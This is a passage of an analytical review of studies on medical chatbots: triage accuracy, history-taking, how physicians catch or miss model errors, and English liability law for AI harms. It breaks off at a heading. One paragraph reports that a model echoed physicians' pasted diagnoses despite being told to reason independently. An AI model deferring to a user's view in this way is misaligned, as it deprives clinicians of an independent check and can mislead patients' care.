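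Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients did much better than people, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations. They also varied far less, choosing the right action either every time or never in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. Their success at naming conditions was unrelated to which scenarios people found hard. A model that plays a patient probably passes on more of what it has read and takes in more of the reply than a person does. A developer who tested a chatbot only on simulated patients would miss the two losses that mattered in this study, the details people left out and the parts of the reply they did not take in.

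The participants were not ill, and each earned £2.25. A person in real pain might read more carefully, or might be too frightened to read much. The experiment took place between August and October 2024, and developers have since replaced all three models. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to know more medicine, but consider it unclear whether people would get better results from them. The main triage studies of 2026 use newer models, but test them on written cases without members of the public. These studies can show whether the models' medical knowledge has improved, but not whether less of it is lost when people consult them.

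### Conflicting results on emergencies

The 2026 studies disagree about how often chatbots miss an emergency. The most alarming figure comes from the Mount Sinai test, in which ChatGPT Health underrated 52% of emergencies. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) report in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that this was 33 of 64 responses, all about either a worsening asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health made no such errors in another 128 responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta.

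The 52% therefore suggests a weakness in illnesses where the patient is still fairly well but could get worse quickly. It doesn't estimate how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general. Ramaswamy and colleagues quote an answer about asthma that mentioned the patient's rising carbon dioxide, an early sign of failing breathing, but then cited the fact that he could still speak in full sentences.

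The figure also depends on how the researchers asked. They required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters, from A for monitoring at home to D for going to the emergency department now, and did not let it ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave six other models the standard versions of the same cases. With the original instructions, the models underrated 17% of the emergencies. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's voice and let the models answer freely, the models underrated 50%. When they kept the patient's wording but required a letter, the models underrated 21%.

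Every free-text answer counted as a miss told the patient to be seen the same day, which the graders scored as C, "within 24–48 hours". Many answers also made the urgency depend on something the patient still had to check or report. A real user could have replied, but in this test the conversation ended there. Advice to be seen the same day could still harm someone whose breathing is failing if it leads them to wait until the afternoon.

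In an earlier experiment by the same team, with a different asthma case, the effect was reversed. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in none of the 25 letter-choice attempts and all 25 free-text ones, and two Claude models were right every time in both formats. Fraile Navarro and colleagues' results show that a percentage from one format is a poor summary of how safe a model is. However, they did not test ChatGPT Health itself, so they cannot show that its 52% was an artefact.

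*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) found mostly the opposite error, with chatbots overrating urgency. The study used 112 written cases, each with one of four levels of urgency. Of the chatbots' 786 errors, 97.1% overrated the urgency. The chatbots underrated 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), each by one level. They were nearly always highly confident, including in all 23 missed emergencies, so asking how sure they were would not have helped a user catch these mistakes.

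These cases were easier than real ones in that each message contained every fact needed for the right decision and was typically more than 500 words long, far more than most people would type. The standard was also uncertain, because two clinicians rating the same case agreed only 63% of the time.

Results for respiratory questions fall in between. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 underrated 4 of 50 high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash underrated 8, and Grok 4.1 underrated 11. Together, the four studies suggest that current chatbots recognise most emergencies when someone describes them fully, and that how often they miss one varies several-fold with the illness, the model and the form of the answer.

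Overstating urgency is less dangerous than understating it, but it still does harm. Suppose 1,000 people consult a chatbot and 20 of them have an emergency. A chatbot that misses 5.5% of emergencies would miss about one. If it also sends a tenth of the other 980 to hospital, 98 people would go unnecessarily, about five for every real emergency it catches. Emergency departments would become more crowded, and users sent there for nothing might ignore the next warning.

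### Asking before advising

Doctors deal with incomplete accounts by taking a history. In a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and the history alone matched the final one in 66 cases. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, cite that result and argue that chatbots should also take a history before giving any advice.

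The researchers wrote four cases that begin with a short, harmless-sounding message and become more serious as the patient reveals more. In one, the patient is vomiting and thinks it may be food poisoning. The patient later mentions having diabetes and skipping an insulin injection, which makes ketoacidosis likely enough that the patient needs urgent care. The researchers tried each case on three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They then repeated the cases with a general instruction to ask first about the facts most likely to change the urgency, correct risky plans, recommend a level of care, and write a summary the patient could read to a clinician.

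The models gave home-care advice in their first reply, before the patient had answered any question, in 9 of 12 runs without the instruction and in none with it. But asking first did not ensure that the models asked the right questions. In another set of runs, a simulated patient revealed facts only when asked. Before the script made the patient mention the skipped insulin, the models' questions uncovered the diabetes in one of three vomiting runs without the instruction and in none of the three with it.

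An instruction can therefore change the order of a conversation more easily than it can give a model a clinician's sense of what information is missing. The study is small, with four cases, one run per model and condition, and no real patients. The final advice was also usually cautious in both conditions, because the models recognised the danger once they had the facts. But the main result agrees with the much larger CARE-BENCH test, where Hua and colleagues found that an instruction improved the scores of 10 of the 11 models, though they still didn't ask for more information often enough.

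The best evidence that a model can take a useful medical history comes from a trial of AMIE with real patients in Boston. But Google built AMIE for this purpose, and the study did not test what patients would have done based on the chat alone, because they saw a doctor afterwards.

In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji says that clinicians draw diagnoses from incomplete accounts every day, and that doing so is the real test for any system that advises patients. Passing that test would not be enough by itself. In the Oxford experiment, a perfect history would have removed only the loss that occurred in conversation. If participants had still passed on half of what the models mentioned, about 47% (0.949 × 0.50) would have named a relevant condition, roughly the same as the control group without a chatbot.

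The rest of the loss depends on how the chatbot gives its advice. A reply that starts with one clear action and includes a plain statement of confidence should be easier to act on than a long one that mixes home remedies, warning signs and questions. The experiments on length and wording support this only indirectly, because they used exam questions and trivia. Researchers would need to repeat the Oxford experiment with a chatbot designed this way to find out whether people make better decisions with it.

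### When there is no doctor or lawyer to ask

Ranji advises patients not to use publicly available models for diagnosis or triage. That is reasonable for someone who can phone a doctor and get an answer the same day, but many people can't, and their alternatives to a chatbot are a search engine, a relative's opinion, or waiting to see what happens.

People do seem to use chatbots in this gap. Hua and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, in which questions about personal symptoms became more common in the evening and at night, when most surgeries are closed. They also cite a 2026 poll in which 41% of those who used AI for health information said a major reason was wanting to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. In law the delay can be longer. In an experiment by Schneiders and colleagues, the model replied almost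 at once, while the lawyers often took days or weeks to send a single paragraph, though they were unpaid.

Bean and colleagues describe the hope that chatbots could become a "new front door" to healthcare, bringing medical knowledge to people who lack it and relieving overburdened services. Their results neither confirm this hope nor rule it out. People using chatbots showed no advantage in deciding what to do over a control group that could search the internet. Chatbots might still help people who would otherwise have looked nothing up, but the experiment didn't include a group like that.

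The case for chatbots is strongest where a mistake would do little harm and the person would otherwise not find out, such as when they want to understand a letter from a landlord or learn what a common drug is for. It is weaker in a possible emergency. A person with no doctor to call can usually still go to an emergency department, and a reassuring answer may stop them from going, as it did the man with double vision.

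## How often professionals catch a model's mistakes

A doctor or lawyer should be more likely than a layperson to notice that a model's answer is wrong. Many professional rules and company policies let a model draft a diagnosis or a contract provided that a qualified person reviews it, and they rely on that review to catch errors. Professionals often see their role the same way. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a study of trainee general practitioners in Germany, most participants said that responsibility for decisions stayed with the physician, although three admitted to a case in which a model's output had nearly swayed them.

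*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and discount evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where a clinician follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where a clinician fails to act because the system raised no alarm. Reviewers can also do damage by rejecting correct advice, so a fair measure of review has to count those rejections as well as the wrong advice they accept.

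### Measuring reliance

For *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook and shows the passages on which it based its answer. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, making 736 decisions in all. For each question, the physician chose an answer alone, saw CORA's answer and the passages, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and then kept or changed the original choice. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved and one got worse.

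*Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the person adopted the AI's answer, out of those where the person was wrong and the AI right:

relative AI reliance = (wrong answers changed to the AI's right one) / (cases where the person was wrong and the AI right)

*Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which the person kept their own answer, out of those where the person was right and the AI wrong:

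relative self-reliance = (right answers kept) / (cases where the person was right and the AI wrong)

A perfect reviewer would score 100% on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Someone who always copied the AI would score 100% on the first and zero on the second. The counts Chanda and colleagues published are enough to reconstruct the outcomes of all 736 decisions.

| Physician's answer before seeing CORA's | CORA right | CORA wrong |
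|---|---|---|
| Right | 473 decisions: 467 stayed right, 6 became wrong | 48 decisions: 31 stayed right, 17 became wrong |
| Wrong | 171 decisions: 110 became right, 61 stayed wrong | 44 decisions: all stayed wrong |

Relative AI reliance was 64.3% (110/171), and relative self-reliance was 64.6% (31/48). The physicians corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, but only 17 of those 23 changes followed wrong advice. In the other six, CORA had agreed with the physician's original answer, so these changes may have been slips or second thoughts.

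CORA was wrong in 92 decisions, and the physician finished with the right answer in 31 of them, about a third. In all 31, the physician had chosen the right answer before seeing CORA's. When the physician's first answer was also wrong, reading CORA's answer and its sources never led the physician to the right one. This suggests that catching a mistake depends heavily on what the reviewer already knows.

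The improvement in accuracy is probably real, but the study cannot show how much of it came from CORA, because every physician saw each question twice and no comparison group just reconsidered the questions or consulted a textbook instead.

### When a source seems to support the answer

The physicians relied on CORA much more when they thought the sources supported its answer. When their first answer was wrong and CORA's was right, they adopted CORA's in 93 of 121 cases (77%) if they thought at least one passage supported it, and in 17 of 50 (34%) if they thought none did. When their first answer was right and CORA's was wrong, they kept their own in 8 of 23 cases (35%) if they thought at least one passage supported CORA's, and in 23 of 25 (92%) if they thought none did.

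Taking the passages seriously was reasonable. On questions that three physicians had rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them thought a passage supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. However, a passage can discuss the right disease and the right drug without establishing the answer. A reader can expose an invented court judgment by looking up the reference, but noticing that a real source doesn't quite support the claim takes careful reading and some knowledge of the subject.

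The 35% figure comes from only 23 decisions, with a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have found the answer convincing for other reasons and then judged its sources generously. A better experiment would vary the correctness of the answer and the quality of the sources separately.

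The model that wrote the answers, Llama-4 Scout, was also weaker than the best models available. The researchers chose it because a clinic could run it on its own computers and keep patients' data there. CORA answered 93.0% of a larger set of questions correctly when it used GPT-5 instead. A stronger model would give physicians fewer mistakes to catch, but the study provides no evidence on whether they would catch a larger share.

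### Physicians given wrong advice on purpose

Other researchers have planted errors to get enough of them to study. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

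The physicians who received error-free recommendations chose the correct diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, against 76.1% for those whose recommendations contained errors. The errors affected only half of the cases, so the drop on those cases was probably about twice the 14-point average difference. The training clearly did not fully protect the physicians from the errors, but the trial cannot show whether it helped, because it had no untrained group.

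The comparison group received good advice, so part of the gap reflects help that the other group never received. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study that also measured accuracy without AI advice. Among 223 healthcare professionals, wrong AI advice reduced diagnostic accuracy well below that baseline.

Experience offers only partial protection against a model's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten images, to build confidence, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

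These experiments measure how professionals respond to wrong advice, so they provide little evidence about how often patients would be harmed. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of an AI system in which pathologists became less accurate after seeing the AI's output in only 0.6% of observations. That is a percentage of all observations, including those in which the AI was right, so it could be low even if pathologists often accepted the AI's mistakes. A hospital needs to know both how often its system makes mistakes and how often its staff notice them.

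Some evidence also suggests that doctors do not simply copy models in practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested a chatbot that prepared patients' information before they saw a specialist. The researchers did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had used its output from those of doctors who had not. However, this does not show that the doctors would have spotted an error.

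### A trial in Kenyan clinics

In the largest test in routine care, the model checked the clinician's work rather than the other way around. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues studied 16 clinics run by Penda Health in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and see patients on their own, typed their notes as usual. A tool called AI Consult sent the notes to GPT-4o, which returned a green signal for no problem, yellow for a minor one or red for a critical one. The officers could ignore the signal.

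Vyonne Njeri, one of the officers, described a useful warning to NPR in a story carried by Michigan Public as *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). She thought a four-month-old boy with a fever had a cold. A yellow box prompted her to check his heart because its rate was high, and she heard a murmur. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri thinks she would otherwise have sent the child home.

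The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Physicians who reviewed 2,000 of the consultations rated the AI group's notes higher. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high as in the comparison group, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. Officers could copy the model's suggestions into the notes, which weakens the ratings as evidence of better care, because the notes could improve without any change in what happened to the patient. The groups did not differ detectably in antibiotic or malaria prescribing, but the numbers for those comparisons were small.

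The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, an unplanned transfer to higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failure occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the other.

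Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. With groups of this size, chance could easily produce a difference of half a percentage point, so the trial would probably have missed the benefit of a tool that prevented one failure in ten. The result makes a large benefit unlikely, but a modest one is still possible. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

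The same limitation applies to harm. Independent reviewers attributed none of the 33 hospital admissions and deaths to the tool, but this does not establish that the tool is safe, because such harm may be rare. If the tool caused one death in every 10,000 patients, only about half a death would be expected in the trial's AI group.

The trial also suggests that clinicians can trust a model too little. A panel of physicians examined 1,000 pieces of advice linked to red alerts and considered 91.8% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in the rest. The panel judged their decision to follow or ignore it unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Only 4.2% of the advice was unsafe or inappropriate, so most of these decisions probably involved neglecting good advice. Unlike the panel, the officers had seen the patients,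 so some may have had reasons that did not appear in the notes.

### Whether review improves on the model alone

Professionals usually do better with AI than without it, but the combination often does no better than the AI alone. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as new studies appear, found that people working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations across 1,955 results. In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. Results varied widely between studies.

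*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) summarises an earlier meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which found that collaboration with AI helped more when people were better than the AI and often reduced performance when the AI was better. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that most of those experiments used older systems that sorted cases into categories, but the newer meta-analysis found the same overall pattern after generative models had become common.

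*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) drew attention in medicine by reporting that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 scored much higher by itself. Some researchers thought the physicians had not known how to question the model. Everett, Bunning and colleagues therefore gave 70 physicians a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with theirs, list disagreements and discuss them (*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, 2026). Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources. With the model, they scored 82% if they answered before seeing its analysis and 85% if they answered after. The model alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of physicians who used it.

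Better design recovered most of the benefit that physicians in the earlier trial had missed, but physicians working with the model did not clearly outperform the model alone. However, the trial was small and used six written cases that already contained the history, examination and test results.

A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers make different mistakes. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions for a person and a model to outperform either alone, and finds that current models often fail to meet them on forecasting tasks. In Chanda and colleagues' data, physicians were initially wrong on 27% of the decisions where CORA was right, but on 48% of those where it was wrong. The questions CORA got wrong tended to be harder for the physicians too, which made them less able to correct its mistakes.

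Reviewers may also treat agreement with a model as stronger confirmation than it is. If a doctor and a model rely on the same outdated guideline, their agreement provides little extra evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that a person who treats overlapping information as independent can make worse decisions with AI than without it.

A simple calculation shows what this means for review as models improve. Let m be the share of the model's answers that are wrong, c the share of those mistakes that the reviewer corrects, and s the share of the model's right answers that the reviewer replaces with wrong ones. The error rate after review is

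m(1 − c) + (1 − m)s

Suppose a model is wrong in a share m of cases, and the professionals reviewing its answers correct a share c of its mistakes but end with a wrong answer in a share s of the cases it got right. Review then reduces errors only if m · c is greater than (1 − m) · s. In the CORA study, m was 12.5%, c was 34% and s was 10.4%. The physicians corrected 31 of CORA's mistakes but ended with a wrong answer in 67 cases where CORA was right. Accepting every answer from CORA would have given 87.5% accuracy, almost five points more than the physicians achieved with its help.

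If c and s stayed the same, review would reduce errors only when the model was wrong more than about 24% of the time. If the model was wrong 2% of the time, a reviewer who caught a third of its mistakes would reduce errors only if they spoiled fewer than about one in 145 of its right answers. Reviewers of a better model therefore need to be more selective, overruling it only for a specific reason, such as a fact it did not have.

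This is a reason to change how professionals review a model's answers, but not yet to remove the professionals. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, but catching the one fatal error in a hundred may outweigh several harmless changes for the worse. The CORA questions also gave physicians no information that the model lacked. In a clinic, a doctor can see that a patient is struggling to breathe or learn that the patient skipped an insulin injection, so c could be much higher.

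### Helping reviewers catch more

There is only weak evidence for the common recommendation that professionals decide before looking at the AI's answer, so that it cannot shape their reasoning. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who answered first scored three points lower overall than those who saw the AI's analysis first, a difference that could easily be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, they scored 8.9 points lower. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) also compared physicians who decided first with those who used AI throughout, and accuracy rose substantially in both groups. Every physician in the CORA study decided first, but they gave up 15 of 23 right answers when a source seemed to support a wrong one.

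When physicians decide first, the model's answer can also become less independent. Physicians in the answer-first group pasted their conclusions into the chat along with the case. In a sample of those cases, the model's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model went first. Its answers tended to match the physician's even though it was instructed to analyse the case independently. A hospital could avoid this by having the model answer before it receives the doctor's opinion, even if the doctor sees the model's answer later.

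Better evidence supports showing users a model's uncertainty. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with AI training used recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with serious errors planted in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a reliability score with a traffic-light colour, based on ratings from three language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

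The trial cannot separate the effects of the benchmark figure and the case-by-case rating. Other models may also detect planted errors more easily than natural ones, because models trained on similar text can share the misconceptions behind natural errors. If all three raters made the same mistake, a green light would make it harder to catch. Still, the approach directs reviewers to particular answers, which they need when a model is mostly reliable.

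Sources that are quick to check should help in principle. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to automation more as its output becomes harder to verify. But readers can treat citations as a substitute for checking. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), three physicians compared three systems' answers to 315 cases: OpenAI's o3 with tools such as literature search, o3 without tools, and GPT-4o. Visible citations were the most common reason for trusting the reasoning of the version with tools. The physicians also ranked 23.9% of its wrong answers first, as the ones they would most readily adopt. Since they had to rank three answers, a top rank sometimes meant only that the alternatives looked worse.

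Chanda and colleagues suggest that systems should warn when a search found little, and indicate whether a passage proves the answer or is only about the same subject. They also suggest requiring an explicit check before a physician changes an answer. These proposals address the failure the researchers observed, but nobody has yet shown that they reduce it.

A model's explanations only sometimes help professionals catch its mistakes. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 radiologists to work without AI or with GPT-4's output as a bare diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Only the step-by-step format changed accuracy significantly, raising it by 12.2 percentage points over no AI. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 63% to 80%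 of the time when it headed a ranked list, but about 30% when it came with step-by-step reasoning.

However, the bare diagnosis did about as well as the step-by-step reasoning at this, and radiologists followed 25% to 31% of its wrong answers. The step-by-step format also produced correct diagnoses more often, and its advantage disappeared on cases where all the formats were equally right or wrong. In an earlier randomised study cited by Bokov and colleagues, explanations that highlighted parts of an image did not stop biased AI advice from lowering clinicians' accuracy. A hospital should therefore test an explanation format with its own staff before relying on it as a safeguard.

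Dividing the task differently may work better. *RareLens* (2026), a study of rare-disease diagnosis, cites evidence that collaboration helps most when people and models make different errors, when reliable AI supports less experienced clinicians, and when the model gathers and organises information for a clinician to review. In the last case, the clinician still needs to ask what is missing.

### Whether regular use erodes skill

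Professionals who rely on a model may become worse at the work they are supposed to check. *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* describes this as a long-term risk, because routine use could give doctors fewer chances to practise diagnosis. Agweyu and colleagues raise the same concern and cite a 2025 observational study that reported a risk that endoscopists lose skill after using AI in colonoscopy. Because the study was observational, other changes over the same period could explain its result. Finding growths on video is also a different skill from reasoning about a case in words.

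For language models, the evidence is mostly indirect. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* finds that structured support from a model can improve trainees' immediate diagnostic performance but may also encourage them to generate fewer hypotheses of their own. The risk may be greater for trainees than for experienced doctors, who learned to diagnose before these tools existed. But clinicians might also learn from a model that gives them feedback on every set of notes. Njeri said that AI Consult helped her remember protocols and new guidelines.

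The Kenyan trial could not show whether using the tool reduces clinicians' skill, because it enrolled patients for less than three months and did not test the officers without the tool afterwards. A direct test would randomly assign clinicians to work with or without a model for a year or more, then compare how well both groups diagnosed patients unaided. If skill did decline, clinicians would catch fewer of the model's mistakes even if the model stayed the same. In the CORA study, physicians caught the model's mistakes only on questions they had already answered correctly.

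## Liability of professionals and companies that use AI to serve others

When a professional misses a model's mistake and it harms a patient or client, a court may have to decide who pays. English courts have hardly begun to do so. In *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, Lavy, Munden and colleagues explain how they think existing law applies to AI harm that nobody intended. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published their work, known as the Legal Statement, on 7 July 2026.

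The Statement is not binding law. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) quotes its warning that it "is not intended to be legal advice". English judges have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider, so this one will probably influence them too. The Statement is still a prediction because, as the Taskforce acknowledges, no court appears to have applied negligence to an AI failure yet. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* explains that the Taskforce exists partly to promote English law. That gives the Taskforce some reason to conclude that English law is good enough.

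### A doctor follows a wrong recommendation

Suppose a woman comes to a hospital with a painful, swollen calf a few days after a long flight. A doctor describes her symptoms to an AI tool, which suggests a muscle strain and recommends rest. The doctor agrees and sends her home. But she has a blood clot, which travels to her lungs and causes lasting injury. To win damages from the doctor for negligence, she must prove that the doctor owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused foreseeable harm.

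A doctor's duty to a patient is easy to prove because it exists whether or not the doctor uses AI. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* gives the Taskforce's example of a radiologist, who owes the same duty when reading a scan by eye or with an AI tool.

Breach of duty is harder to prove. Under the *Bolam* test, from a 1957 case, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have acted the same way. The *Bolitho* case later added that their opinion must be logically defensible. Browne Jacobson's *Damned if they do, damned if they don't* applies both tests to a clinician who follows wrong AI advice. The tool's error does not by itself prove a breach. The patient has to show that no responsible body of doctors would have relied on the tool as this clinician did, or that an opinion supporting that reliance is not logically defensible.

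The doctor could be in breach just by choosing a tool without finding out whether anyone had tested it for this purpose. The Taskforce also expects professionals to understand the tools they use and to check the output. If the doctor accepted "muscle strain" without examining the leg or asking about recent travel, the woman would have a strong case. According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the court will need expert evidence on what a reasonable professional would have done in that task and situation.

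Lawyers face similar tests. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) gives the Taskforce's example of a lawyer who uses AI to assess a client's chances of winning without telling the client. That is probably a breach, and so is putting confidential papers into an insecure system. But telling the client about the AI does not excuse careless work.

Because doctors have used these tools for only a few years, experts may disagree about what counts as responsible practice. The experiments on review could also help the defence. If most competent doctors would have missed a particular mistake, the defence can truthfully say that a responsible colleague might have missed it too. The court could still reject that argument under *Bolitho* if one obvious question would have exposed the error.

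To prove causation, the woman must show that she would probably have avoided the injury but for the breach. If prompt treatment would have prevented it in 70% of patients like her, she can recover full damages. If the figure is 40%, she will ordinarily recover nothing, because prompt treatment would probably have failed anyway.

AI hardly complicates this if the complaint is that the doctor should have ordered a scan, but it does so much more if the complaint is that the doctor misused the tool, for example by not mentioning the flight. The woman must then show what the tool would have recommended if the doctor had mentioned the flight. Clyde & Co warn that this may be hard to reconstruct. A model's answers vary, and the developer may have withdrawn the version the doctor used.

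The Taskforce suggests that experts could fill the gap by running the tool again with different inputs. If the same version recommended a scan in 80 out of 100 attempts when the prompt included the flight, the woman would have good evidence that it would probably have recommended one on the day. The same result from a newer version would be much weaker evidence.

Missing records can also help the claimant. If a defendant's breach has made something hard to prove, the court may judge the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. Mandagere gives the example of a professional who should have recorded a decision about whether an output was reliable but did not. Clyde & Co therefore advise clinicians to record why they used a tool, what they typed into it, and why they agreed with its answer.

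If causation cannot be proved because of a limit of science rather than a missing record, a court might draw on the *Fairchild* case. In that case, the claimants had cancer from asbestos but could not prove which exposure had caused it, and the House of Lords accepted proof that a defendant had materially increased the risk. The Taskforce raises this only as a possibility for opaque AI systems. It also considers cases in which several parties materially contributed to one injury.

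Foreseeability should be easy to establish here. The doctor could not have predicted why the model would get the diagnosis wrong, but any doctor can foresee that sending home a patient with a blood clot may injure her.

### The hospital's duty when its doctor was careful

Suppose instead that the hospital had tested the tool and the doctor had examined the leg, asked sensible questions and had good reason to accept the answer. Clyde & Co expect a claim against the doctor to fail, because the doctor did not breach the duty of care. The woman is just as badly injured, so she would seek compensation from the hospital or the developer.

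An employer is normally liable for an employee's negligence under *vicarious liability*, which makes one person legally responsible for another's wrong. The doctrine does not cover an AI tool's mistakes, because a machine is not a legal person and cannot commit a wrong in law. If a hospital replaced a careless radiologist with a program that made the same mistakes, its patients could no longer seek compensation through vicarious liability unless an employee had been careless in using the program.

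A *non-delegable duty* can fill part of the gap. An organisation with such a duty can give the work to someone else but stays liable if they do it carelessly. Hospitals owe such a duty to their patients, and employers owe one to their staff to provide a safe system of work. The Taskforce added this subject after consulting on a draft that omitted it. In its example, an NHS Trust (the public body that runs a hospital) buys a diagnostic tool and cannot escape liability to an injured patient by blaming the tool's developer for a defect.

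The outcome is less clear if the developer was careful too. A&O Shearman understand the Taskforce to mean that the Trust could be liable for a fault in the tool even after taking all reasonable steps, and Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) gives much the same reading. But Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech old law part 2*, trace the duty to a Supreme Court case, *Woodland*, in which the organisation is liable for the *negligence* of whoever performs the work. If courts keep to that wording, the woman would have to prove that somebody had been careless, which is harder than proving that the tool was wrong. A court would also have to accept that buying a tool counts as delegating the diagnosis.

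These duties are also rare. Deka Chambers' *Outsourcing of NHS services* (2020) describes a High Court ruling that an NHS body did not owe such a duty to patients whose primary care it had outsourced. The claimant had sued the NHS body because one of the other two defendants was insured for only £3 million and the other had no insurance for her claim. A patient who gets bad advice at a local surgery may therefore be worse off than one who gets the same advice in a hospital.

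### What the Taskforce expects of developers

Whether a developer owes patients a duty depends largely on how specific its product is. An application developer that makes a tool for reading scans may owe them a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to detect. A foundation-model developer, which builds a general-purpose model that other companies adapt, is unlikely to owe one for uses it could not foresee.

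This may protect foundation-model developers less in medicine than in other fields. So many people ask ChatGPT about their health that OpenAI could hardly call medical use unforeseeable. A patient would still have to prove that the company was careless, and good testing and safeguards would be evidence that it was not.

The Taskforce also thinks application developers who release updates to address risks may be more likely to have assumed a duty of care. A&O Shearman find this surprising, because it seems to penalise developers for making their products safer. They expect the effect to be small, since a developer that owed a duty anyway could be in breach if it knew of a danger and did nothing about it.

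More autonomy increases the developer's risk of liability. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the Taskforce's view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. For deliberate misuse, by contrast, Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) gives the analogy of a knife manufacturer, who knows that criminals use knives but is not generally liable for stabbings.

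### Blame for a system the doctor cannot inspect

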